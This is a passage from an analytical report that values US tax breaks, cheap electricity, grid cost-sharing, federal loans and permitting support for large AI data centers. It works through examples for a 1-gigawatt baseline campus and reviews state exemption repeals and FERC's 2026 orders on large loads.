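| Total | $100.00 | $21.00 | $18.40 |

With bonus depreciation, the company saves the full $21 in the first year. The gain is $21.00 − $18.40 = $2.60, or 2.6% of the equipment's price. For the baseline's first set of IT equipment, the gain is about $690 million, a little over a third of the sales tax exemption.

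The gain is 2.0% of the price at a 6% discount rate and 3.1% at 10%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues get a lower value, equivalent to about $0.6 billion for a 1-gigawatt site over twelve years. At their 6% rate, the method here gives $1.3 billion for three sets of chips, about twice as much. That is a large disagreement, but even the higher figure is well below the value of the sales tax exemption over the same period.

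Single-year figures can make the write-off look much bigger than it is. A company could deduct the full $26.53 billion cost of the baseline's equipment in the year it bought it, instead of the ordinary 20%, which would cut that year's tax bill by an extra $4.5 billion. The company will pay nearly all of that later, when it has no deductions left for the same chips. Yau and colleagues counted $50 billion in federal tax avoided by three companies in 2025, but part of that is probably also tax the companies will pay later.

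A company also needs enough taxable profit to use the write-off. Microsoft can set a large deduction against its software earnings immediately, but a developer that is losing money has to carry the deduction forward to a profitable year. That developer may do better by renting chips from a company that can use the deduction now.

### Property tax abatements

Local governments tax land and buildings every year, and in many places they tax business equipment too. An abatement waives part of the bill for a fixed period. In a related arrangement, a payment in lieu of taxes, the company pays an agreed sum instead of the normal tax. An abatement's yearly value is the property's assessed value, times the tax rate, times the share waived. Suppose a county charges 1% and waives 80% of it on the baseline's $11.37 billion of buildings, cooling and electrical plant:

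$11.37 billion × 1% × 80% = $91 million a year

If the county also taxes servers and assesses them on average at half their purchase price, the same abatement on the IT equipment would add $106 million a year. Together, the two abatements equal about a quarter of the baseline's power bill. The rate, the share and the assessment are invented for this example, and real ones vary widely by county.

Property tax is also how local governments profit from data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers supply almost 45% of county revenue from 3% of the land, according to Walczak. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that the investments companies reported for fiscal 2025 will bring in $2.08 billion of local tax over five years and $994 million of state tax. The state bears most of the cost of the sales tax exemption, while the counties collect most of the resulting tax revenue.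 That helps explain why a county may welcome a data center that the state's budget writers resent. These estimates leave out any tax relief that the counties themselves give data centers, and they assume that every site that used the exemption was built because of it.

### What states expected to pay

Most states adopted their exemptions when data centers were smaller, and the cost has since risen far above early expectations. The rows for Georgia and Illinois compare an early year's cost with a recent one because their figures are not forecasts.

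| State | Forecast or early cost | Recent cost | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million (forecast for fiscal 2025) | Nearly $1.6 billion (2025) | 12 |
| Texas | $130 million (initial estimate) | Over $1 billion (fiscal 2025) | 8 |
| Virginia | $80–100 million a year (earlier estimates) | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025, state estimate) | 16–20 |
| Georgia | $10 million (2020) | $625 million | 63 |
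| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million (four years into the program) | 37 |

*Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reports that in 2024, Ohio based its forecast on companies' past claims. That method fails when a single project can exceed all previous claims combined. At Ohio's 5.75% state rate, $1.6 billion of waived tax corresponds to about $28 billion of purchases, only slightly more than the baseline campus's first set of IT equipment. Ohio also sets no limit on how many agreements it can sign or how much revenue it can forgo.

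Ohio's 2014 agreement with Amazon gave the company a full tax exemption that could last through 2055, and the state expected it to cost $77 million, according to Bloomberg Tax. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the exemption, says Amazon's later expansions could raise the cost to 20 times that, or about $1.5 billion. The state has little power to reopen the agreement.

Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that the Texas exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. Three years earlier, the state comptroller had projected about $180 million for the 2027–28 budget period. The office now expects $3.2 billion over two years, which Cobler and Mahajan think is far too low. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption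 for data centers is growing* that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that had qualified by July 2026, and found six of the 20 out of compliance.

Georgia's cost is particularly uncertain. Bloomberg Tax reported $625 million early in 2026, while Robinson gives $2.5 billion for 2026, including local tax. Local rates in Georgia are roughly as high as the 4% state rate, so adding local tax would about double the Bloomberg Tax figure. The rest of the gap must come from growth or a revised estimate.

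JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, attributes the rise in the exemption's reported cost, from $80–100 million a year to over $1 billion in fiscal 2024, both to more data centers and to better reporting, so some of the earlier estimates were wrong when the state made them. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group that opposes the exemption, puts the 2025 cost at 900 times the original estimate, which would make that estimate about $2 million. But few companies had used the program when that estimate was made, so it does little to explain what went wrong later. The institute's more useful comparison is with the state's forecast when it renewed the exemption in 2016, which put the 2021 cost at $56.6 million.

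Two figures circulate for fiscal 2025, $1.6 billion and $1.94 billion, and both come from the state. The larger is the Virginia Department of Taxation's total of what operators reported, and it includes local revenue. The smaller is the estimate in the Commonwealth of Virginia's annual financial report. The local sales tax of 1% probably accounts for the difference:

$1.94 billion − ($33.18 billion × 1%) = $1.61 billion

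The financial report doesn't explain its estimate, so the match is only suggestive. $1.94 billion is the better figure for the total cost to the public, and $1.6 billion is better for the cost to the state government alone. The department did not verify the operators' numbers, and some companies claimed more tax relief than their reported equipment would justify, possibly because they had listed exempt chillers as construction rather than equipment.

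State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and $1.35 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Virginia Business. Both forecasts are below the 2025 cost on either measure. They look low given that operators' exempt purchases in the state rose by half in a year, unless they cover only part of the tax.

### Subsidy or ordinary tax design

Any estimate of forgone revenue depends on the state's ordinary tax rules. Walczak argues that a sales tax should fall on the final consumer and exempt what businesses buy to make their products. If a state taxes a furniture maker's saws and then the finished table, the customer pays twice, once in the tax on the table and once through its higher price. Economists call this pyramiding. Taxing the saws also pushes production to states that don't tax them.

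On this view, a server is production equipment, like a saw in a factory. States had written their exemptions for factory machinery with physical goods in mind, and the definitions didn't fit data centers. When states began extending the same relief to servers in the late 2000s, they were competing for projects, so they presented it as an incentive and attached conditions. Walczak thinks this led the public to mistake normal tax treatment for a favor. He also objects to calling Ohio's $1.6 billion a cost, since data centers that grow faster than expected take no money out of the treasury.

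Good Jobs First, a group that tracks state and local subsidies, calls the exemptions subsidies and wants states to end them. Its analyst Kasia Tarczynska told Bloomberg Tax that data centers bring very few jobs and little economic development. The group estimates that data center tax breaks cost Virginia more than $2 billion in 2025 and its schools more than $250 million in 2024, as Perez reports for the news site Dogwood. In Ohio, companies with active agreements promised 496 jobs in return for exemptions that the state valued at $549 million when it signed the agreements, or about $1.1 million per job. At the exemptions' current cost, the amount per job would be several times higher.

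Comparing how states tax data center equipment with how they tax other industries' equipment is a fair test of the two positions. According to Walczak, 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt manufacturing machinery by right, meaning that a factory owes no sales tax on it and needs no agreement. Only New York and West Virginia exempt equipment by right for all data centers. Walczak counts 39 states that treat data center equipment worse than factory equipment, five that treat the two alike, and one, Mississippi, that treats data center equipment better.

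Data centers are worse off than factories in two different ways. In eight of the 39 states, including California, New Jersey, Arizona and Ohio, a new data center pays a higher rate than a factory. In most of the other 31, a large data center that meets the conditions pays no tax, like a factory, and is worse off only because its exemption comes with paperwork, promises and time limits. A pledge to create 50 jobs is a minor burden for a company spending billions of dollars, but a small data center that can't reach the threshold pays the full tax.

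The comparison with factories supports the National Taxpayers Union's position, at least for large sites. Texas's manufacturing exemption costs the state $11.5 billion a year and draws no opposition, although that figure also covers materials, so it is a poor comparison for a tax break on equipment. The number of jobs doesn't change the principle either, since a factory run entirely by robots would still get its machinery tax-free.

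Data centers can also be compared with businesses other than factories. Walczak accepts that every state taxes some business purchases, so "ordinary" treatment is a matter of degree. Virginia's data center exemption lets an operator with a $150 million campus buy servers tax-free, but a company that puts a few of the same servers in its own office can't use it. According to The Commonwealth Institute, citing JLARC, five companies received 82% of the benefit. By the WTO's test, that makes the exemption specific in practice as well as in law. Lawmakers have also withdrawn tax relief from manufacturers. Texas ended a program that spared them school property taxes when its cost passed $1 billion a year.

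It makes sense to keep the $1.86 billion figure and describe it as the saving compared with a state that taxes servers at the full rate, as California does. That saving lowers the cost of AI computing, whatever it is called. Compared with how factories are taxed, the advantage is close to zero in most states. In New York and West Virginia, the exemption should be listed with general measures such as bonus depreciation.

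Most other countries with a consumption tax charge it on the value each business adds, as Walczak notes, so a company there can generally recover the tax it pays on its servers. An American exemption puts a campus in roughly the same position. Counting the exemption as $1.86 billion of American support, but nothing for a country that refunds the same kind of tax to every business, would make the United States look more generous than it is.

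### Pauses, repeals and Virginia's new tax

Several states cut back their exemptions during 2026. The effect on a campus's value depends heavily on whether the state stops accepting new applicants or taxes replacement chips at sites already running.

| State | Action in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | No new applications after the May meeting of its tax credit board | Pause |
| Illinois | No new agreements from July 1 | Pause |
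| Massachusetts | No applications accepted for now | Pause |
| Arizona | Three-year moratorium on new incentives | Temporary, by law |
| Washington | Replacement servers lose their exemption from July 1 | Partial repeal |
| Maine | Sites opening from August 1 lose certain incentives | Repeal for new sites |
| Virginia | Exemption kept, new tax on data centers' electricity | New tax |
| Pennsylvania | Exemption kept, new reporting rules | No change |

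Governors ordered the pauses in Ohio and Illinois, and their successors could lift them without a legislative vote. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, who leaves office in January 2027, stopped new applications while a committee of lawmakers studies the industry. Companies with existing agreements keep them. The last projects approved before the pause got half the tax waived for 10 years. The same terms would be worth about $2.2 billion to the baseline campus because they would cover its first set of chips and two replacements. Arizona's moratorium is firmer than a governor's pause because it is part of the state budget, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June.

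The repeals are fewer and narrower. Leddy (2026) reports in *States diverge on data center tax incentives* that Maine's new law removes an exemption for business equipment, among other things. Nebraska's governor ended access to one incentive program by executive order in July. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and widened it in 2025. A tax lawyer there told Leddy that dozens of data centers are arriving.

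Washington's law may be the most important precedent, though the state's market is modest. Operators there had expected the exemption on replacement servers to last until at least 2048. In the baseline, replacements account for $2.64 billion of the exemption's $4.49 billion value over twelve years, so a similar law would remove nearly 60% of the value after the owner had built the campus. An investor can rely on the saving on the first set of chips but should discount the rest for political risk. In late 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the exemption for new data centers as well. He expects this to raise more than $25 million a year, but the legislature would have to approve it.

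Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption and its House wanted to keep it, and the dispute held up the state budget for months. In June they settled on keeping it and taxing data centers' electricity, the first statewide tax of its kind, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. Lawmakers limited the tax to $1.2 billion over two years, as Virginia Business reports. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Robinson gives 11 cents, but that must be a slip, because at 11 cents the baseline campus alone would owe $1.1 billion a year. At the correct rate it would owe:

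10.07 billion kWh × $0.011 = $111 million a year

The exemption saves the same campus about $388 million a year at Virginia's sales tax rate, so the new tax takes back a little under 30% of that saving. The exemption still makes it cheaper to replace old chips, while the new tax makes it more expensive to run them, so together they favor operators who often upgrade to more efficient equipment.

Pennsylvania had not repealed its tax exemption for data centers by mid-September, and Amazon was still claiming it. The state House voted in June to revoke the exemption, with support from both parties (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). A month later Corbley (2026), in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*, wrote that the legislature had passed a repeal. Both chambers had approved repeal language, but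 none of it reached the governor (Direct Message News, *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031*, 2026). The budget left the exemption untouched (Huangpu, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*, 2026), and the one data center measure that became law requires operators to report their energy use.

Texas could make a bigger change than any of these states. Its legislature meets in January 2027, and Joan Huffman, chair of the Senate finance committee, told Cobler and Mahajan that she may file a bill to repeal the exemption. Repeal would add about $1.7 billion to the cost of the first set of IT equipment for a new 1-gigawatt campus, at the state's 6.25% rate and excluding local tax.

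## Valuing cheap electricity and grid investment in the United States

Virginia's new electricity tax would cost the baseline campus $111 million a year. A utility can shift sums of similar size between a data center and its other customers by how it divides grid costs. These shifts don't appear in any state budget, so an analyst has to break the power bill into its components to find this support.

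### The parts of a power bill

The baseline campus draws 1,150 megawatts, including cooling, and pays about $755 million a year for power. The table splits that bill for a campus served by PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. The capacity price comes from PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2026. The energy and transmission prices are round numbers chosen for the example, and local delivery is the rest of the bill.

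| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity as power plants produce it | 10.07 million MWh × $45 | $453 million |
| Capacity | Plants' promise to be available at peak times | 1,150 MW × $329.17 a day × 365 | $138 million |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines and substations | 1,150 MW × $100,000 | $115 million |
| Local delivery | Equipment near the site, metering, fees | Remainder | $49 million |

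In PJM, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the energy price paid to all of them. A new campus that brings more expensive plants into use raises the price for everyone, including itself. In much of the South and West, a single utility owns both the plants and the power lines, and state regulators base its rates on average cost. If serving a campus there requires more expensive fuel, the campus therefore pays less than it costs to supply.

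The two systems also pay for capacity differently. PJM buys it in auctions, one year at a time. A Southern utility builds a plant and recovers the cost from its customers over several decades, so if a data center leaves after ten years, the other customers may have to pay the remaining cost.

Transmission owners add up the yearly cost of their network, known as the revenue requirement, and divide it among users according to their share of peak demand. The total includes the cost of a new line even if the line serves a single campus. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted $4.3 billion in connection costs that utilities put into rates everyone pays, although local delivery should be the easiest cost to bill to the right customer because nobody else uses the equipment.

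### One upgrade, charged two ways

Suppose a transmission network costs $2.3 billion a year and its users have a combined peak demand of 23,000 megawatts. Each megawatt then pays $100,000. The baseline campus arrives and needs a $500 million upgrade, and the yearly cost of financing, depreciation, taxes and upkeep is 12% of that, or $60 million. If all customers share the upgrade, the campus pays:

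($2,300 million + $60 million) × 1,150 ÷ 24,150 = $112 million a year

| Case | Campus pays ($ million) | Other customers pay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No campus and no upgrade | 0 | 2,300 |
| Campus pays for the upgrade and a share of the old network | 170 | 2,190 |
| All customers share the upgrade | 112 | 2,248 |
| All customers share the upgrade, but the campus never opens | 0 | 2,360 |

Sharing the upgrade's cost with other customers saves the campus $57 million a year, about 8% of its power bill and 0.7% of the baseline's total yearly cost. The other customers still pay $52 million a year less than they would without the campus, because it pays part of the cost of the existing network. A utility can therefore truthfully tell households that a data center has lowered their bills even while they subsidize it. If the upgrade costs more than $115 million a year, or about $960 million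 to build, the campus raises their bills instead.

A data center company might object that under the second row it pays twice, for its own upgrade and for the old network. If it owed only the larger of the two, it would pay about $110 million, and the subsidy would disappear. That standard is reasonable for a line that other customers will also use. For a line built for one campus, which also relies on the rest of the network, $57 million is the better estimate.

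### Why a higher capacity price is not a subsidy

PJM's capacity auction pays nearly every plant in a given area the same price. When supply is tight, a little extra demand can raise that price sharply for old and new plants alike. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor PJM employs to watch for abuses, estimated how much of the cost came from data centers by rerunning each auction without their existing and forecast demand and comparing the totals.

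| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centers | Baseline campus would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | $12 million |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $113 million |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $138 million |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $140 million |

The monitor's estimates for the last three auctions total $23.1 billion, about half of the auctions' total cost. Households and data centers both pay the higher price, and the money goes to the owners of power plants. The baseline campus would owe $126 million more for the year from June 2026 than at the 2024 price. None of the $23.1 billion makes computing cheaper, so it does not belong in an estimate of support for AI, although campaigners often describe it as households subsidizing AI.

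The monitor's method holds supply fixed, although some owners would have closed plants if data centers had not pushed up demand. It also includes demand that PJM had only forecast. The monitor attributed part of the 2025 increase to PJM's own rules, such as those for how much each plant counts toward the total. The estimates are a fair account of what each auction would have cost without data centers, but they are a poor guide to what power would cost if data centers had never been built.

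There is a subsidy of a kind in the same market, and it comes from the price cap. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission. In April 2026 it extended PJM's existing cap and floor, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM calculated that without the cap, the price for the year from June 2027 would have been $529.80. For the baseline campus, the difference is worth:

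($529.80 − $333.44) × 1,150 × 365 = $82 million a year

That is more than the campus saved in the upgrade example. The cap gives every buyer the same relief, so it counts as a general measure. Plant owners bear its immediate cost, and it also weakens the incentive to build new plants. The auction for that year fell 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to Certrec, a compliance firm.

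### Why the price studies disagree

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that Ostrovsky cites seems to contradict the monitor. It compared states' average retail electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 with their growth in demand, allowing for factors such as gas prices and support for rooftop solar. Demand growth of 10% was associated with an inflation-adjusted price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, likely because, as in the upgrade example, higher sales spread the grid's fixed cost over more kilowatt-hours.

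Part of the effect could come from averaging alone. Suppose a state sells 100 million megawatt-hours a year at an average of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the baseline campus is added at 7.5 cents. The average falls to 11.6 cents even if no existing customer pays less. An average across all customers therefore can't show whether households gained.

The two results also cover different periods. Berkeley Lab's data end in 2024, while PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. In the earlier period, many states still had spare capacity in their power plants and lines. PJM now has little of that spare capacity left. It forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The utility AES Ohio expects its peak demand to nearly triple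 by 2032.

How a shortage affects prices also varies by region, because most states outside PJM have no comparable auction. A shortage in Georgia leads the utility to build, and the cost reaches customers gradually as regulators approve new rates, without a sudden jump in what every plant earns. Even a large cost shift there could take years to appear in retail prices.

Both findings can be right because the monitor measured wholesale cost in a tight market, while Berkeley Lab measured retail prices mostly before markets tightened. Berkeley Lab's finding is a reasonable guide for a region with spare capacity, but not for PJM's customers in 2026. Spare capacity may also become scarcer elsewhere. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity by the end of the decade, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI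 Future*.

### Federal loans to power companies

A government loan to a utility supports the utility directly and the data centers it serves only indirectly. In February 2026 the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, two subsidiaries of the Southern Company. The department expects the package to add more than 16 gigawatts of supply and save customers $7 billion.

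The subsidy is the gap between the government's interest rate and what a private lender would charge, times the amount outstanding. With the loans fully drawn, each percentage point is worth:

$26.5 billion × 1% = $265 million a year

The department's $7 billion figure implies a plausible gap between the government's interest rate and the market rate. If all of it came from cheaper interest over an assumed 30 years, the government's rate would be about 0.9 percentage points lower with the principal repaid at the end, or 1.7 points lower with the principal repaid in equal yearly amounts. The $7 billion would be worth much less in today's money. With equal yearly repayments, each point of difference saves $4.1 billion in total, but only $2.4 billion after discounting at 6%.

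The utilities receive the saving first. State regulators set rates to cover a utility's actual borrowing costs, so customers should get most of it after the next rate review. Data centers then share it with everyone else. If the baseline campus received a share in proportion to its part of the 16 gigawatts, each point would be worth:

$265 million × 1,150 ÷ 16,000 = $19 million a year

That is 2.5% of its power bill. Households may gain less than the department's figure if the utilities are expanding mainly to serve data centers, because much of the saving would then be on borrowing that households never needed. Taxpayers carry the risk that a borrower defaults, so the subsidy is real even if the government makes a profit on the interest.

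In November 2025, the department gave Constellation a $1 billion loan to help restart the Three Mile Island reactor that was not involved in the 1979 accident, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Each percentage point the loan takes off Constellation's interest rate would save the company $10 million a year, or about $1.50 per megawatt-hour if the 835-megawatt reactor runs 90% of the time.

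Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. Constellation negotiates its prices, and no regulator requires it to pass on savings from cheaper borrowing. Because the contract was signed more than a year before the loan, Constellation probably keeps most of the savings, unless the two companies had already allowed for a federal loan in the price. Microsoft may gain more from the plant reopening at all, but that gain is due to the loan only if Constellation would not have restarted the plant with private money.

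### Orders that keep old plants open

The Energy Department can also maintain supply by ordering plants to stay available in an emergency, under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered it to stay open. By the end of September, the order had cost the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, $80 million after income from selling the power. FERC allowed the company to recover such costs from customers across the northern and central Midwest, not only its own.

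At that pace the plant would cost a little over $220 million a year. If users with a combined peak demand of 100,000 megawatts shared the bill, the baseline campus would pay about $2.5 million. Like everyone else, it would get a slightly more reliable grid and perhaps slightly cheaper power. These orders are general support, though the case for them rests partly on rising demand, and data centers account for much of the rise.

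Recovering the money can be difficult. On October 19, 2026, FERC again rejected a proposal by TransAlta to recover the cost of keeping a unit at its Centralia plant in Washington State available under a government order, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The company may try again, but its shareholders bear the cost until FERC accepts a proposal.

### The pledge and the June orders

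Since early 2026, federal policy has moved toward making data centers pay for the power and grid infrastructure they need. In March, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the Department of Energy, they pledged to build, bring or buy new power supplies, pay for all new delivery infrastructure they require, and negotiate separate electricity rates. They also pledged to invest in local jobs and coordinate with grid operators.

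If a company kept the second promise in full, its campus would lose the $57 million a year in the upgrade example. A promise to the White House doesn't change electricity rates, though the department writes that the pledge "requires" these things. A utility can enforce the pledge only once its terms are in a contract or a tariff, the official document that sets a utility's or grid operator's prices and terms.

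On June 18, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform the rules for large users in those tariffs. The orders did not change any tariff or prescribe new rules, as Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appears unjust because it does too little to prevent cost shifting. It also proposed defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing a grid connection with a power plant.

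FERC's main proposal is a standard cost recovery agreement. Whoever buys transmission service for the data center, usually its utility, would promise a minimum payment toward the network's cost and post financial security. The payment would be due even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. FERC also wants PJM to publish the cost of the upgrades that large loads require in one searchable place, so that state regulators can tell who caused which costs.

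In the upgrade example, such an agreement would solve the problem in the last row of the table, where the campus never opens, but not the one in the third row, where the campus opens and everyone shares the cost of the upgrade. FERC said it did not intend to question PJM's existing methods of dividing such costs. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected in July that the order "fails to address cost allocation of network upgrades". Their objection is fair, because shared upgrades are the part of the problem that amounts to a lasting subsidy.

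FERC says its authority doesn't extend to household bills. It decides what utilities pay for transmission, and states decide how each utility divides that cost among its customers. State rules alone can't fully protect customers either, so a full solution needs both levels of government. Kansas, for example, makes large users commit to minimum payments, but its regulators told FERC that this can't protect Kansas customers if a regional grid operator builds lines for data centers in other states and those data centers never open.

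On the same day, FERC issued a separate order, with more immediate force, on data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. FERC accepted certain rates and terms for three new transmission services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). One service lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of firm service instead of enough for its whole demand. If charges were proportional to the amount reserved, a campus that met most of its needs from the co-located plant and reserved 200 megawatts would pay $20 million a year for transmission instead of $115 million.

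That saving is fair if the campus never draws more than 200 megawatts from the grid. But if it relies on the grid whenever its own plant fails, other customers are paying for its backup. According to Certrec, Commissioner Judy Chang argued for a minimum charge to guard against this when FERC first ordered the new services in December 2025.

### PJM's rejected plan and its shrinking shortfall

PJM was also trying to deal with the shortage of power plants. Its market monitor had wanted large users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, but FERC denied the monitor's complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. PJM's board chose to connect large users sooner but to ask more of those that did not bring their own supply.

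The resulting plan, PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), had two main parts. In an emergency, new large users without enough new supply of their own would cut their demand before households lost power. Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would also exclude these users' demand when it calculated how much capacity to buy. The second part mattered more for prices because it would have stopped that demand from raising the capacity price for everyone.

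FERC rejected both parts on October 9. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It did accept PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads. The decision largely leaves states to decide whose power to cut first (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). As a result, demand from new data centers will also keep raising capacity prices, up to the cap.

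PJM's other measure was a special purchase of new supply, called the reliability backstop, to cover the shortfall. It had planned to take offers from September 30, but on September 29 FERC suspended the plan for five months and opened a review of issues including how PJM would divide the cost. PJM then postponed the purchase, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). The Energy Department pressed PJM to track which projects go ahead and which shrink or fail, so that PJM could charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible.

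By early November the planned purchase had shrunk dramatically. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, it could be as small as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies whom Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cites. Had PJM bought the original amount, somebody would have had to pay for 6,170 megawatts that the new forecasts no longer called for. Even at the capped auction price, that would have cost:

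6,170 MW × $333.44 × 365 = $751 million a year

New plants would probably have cost more than that. So overestimating demand can cost customers more than a subsidy to any single campus, without making computing cheaper for anyone. This strengthens the case for FERC's minimum payments, even though they don't change how the cost of upgrades is shared.

On November 16 the regional grid operators filed their responses to the June orders. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers' own capacity and clearer cost data (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on the proposals. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

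### Which duties bind

Much of what looks like a federal requirement was still a promise or a proposal in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | Companies that signed | None until a contract or tariff includes it |
| Terms for co-located data centers | PJM, utilities and data centers | Binding in part, with more details to come |
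| Registry of large loads | PJM | Binding |
| Standard cost recovery agreements | PJM, transmission owners and utilities | Preliminary finding only |
| Emergency cuts for data centers without new supply | Large users in PJM | None, because FERC rejected the plan |
| Cost of the backstop purchase | PJM's utilities and their customers | Unsettled |
| Cost recovery agreements already signed | Companies that signed | Binding |
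| Virginia's minimum bills | Very large users | Binding from January 2027 |

The firmest obligations come from individual contracts and state rules. FERC noted several agreements that guarantee a transmission owner a minimum revenue from a large user. In one, AES Ohio promised to credit Amazon's payments against the cost of its network, so that other customers benefit. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO is using a separate affiliate to supply large users. FERC approved the affiliate's power contracts in November, according to Troutman Energy Report.

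Virginia's regulators have gone further with Dominion, the state's largest utility. Its customers that need 25 megawatts or more will have to pay for 14 years for at least 85% of the transmission and delivery capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, whether they use it or not. For the baseline campus, the minimum for transmission alone would be about $98 million a year at the example's price. Like FERC's proposed agreements, the rule protects other customers if a campus closes or never uses all the capacity it reserved, but it doesn't make the campus pay the full cost of its own upgrades.

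FERC's June orders apply only to regional grid operators, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) points out. Georgia Power and Alabama Power, the two utilities with the $26.5 billion in federal loans, do not belong to one, so they are outside FERC's main effort to stop cost shifting. How much their data center customers pay depends mostly on state regulators in Georgia and Alabama.

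## Valuing federal land and faster permits in the United States

State and local officials have much of the control over when a data center can open and what it pays for power. The federal government can lease its land and shorten its own reviews, and since 2025 it has tried to do both. The value of that help depends on which approval would otherwise have delayed the project.

### The approvals a large site needs

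A developer on private land usually starts with zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. A campus of this size often needs a rezoning or a special permit, which requires public hearings and a vote. The table lists the other main approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | Time | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or town | Often several months, longer if residents object | Very little on private land |
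| Federal environmental review | Federal agencies | Legal limit of 1 year for a short study, 2 years for a full one | Shorten, narrow or waive it |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency | Legal limit of 1 year for a major source of pollution | Change the rules the state applies |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Median of 34 months from request to agreement for power plants | Change the rules in most regions |

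The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions, such as leasing land, lending money or letting a company fill in a wetland. Congress set the review deadlines in the table in 2023, and agencies can extend them. A data center on private land often needs no NEPA review because it involves no federal decision. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, attributes some of the recent speed to a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act, so that fewer sites need a federal permit.

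The air permit covers diesel backup generators and any gas turbines on the site. State agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and their one-year deadline for a decision starts only when the application is complete. The federal government can relax the rules, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to do in September 2025 for construction work that causes no emissions, but it can't require state agencies to hire more engineers.

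Interconnection usually takes longest. The grid operator first models how the new plant or user would change power flows at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator designs the connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that for power plants that signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34.2 months, and the median wait for the whole process had reached 55 months. Large users go through a separate but similar queue, so these figures are only a rough guide to a data center's wait.

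The queue is slow partly because it costs little to join. Developers ask for connections before they have customers, and some file requests in several places for one project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 gigawatts of connections on the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Most of those data centers will never be built, but the operator can't tell in advance which ones.

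Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast track, which would favor developers who lose the most by waiting. The federal government could impose a similar system on most regional grids through FERC, but not on the Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority. Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC in October 2025 to consider reforms for large users, according to the Department of Energy. FERC then issued its orders in June 2026.

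### Only the longest wait counts

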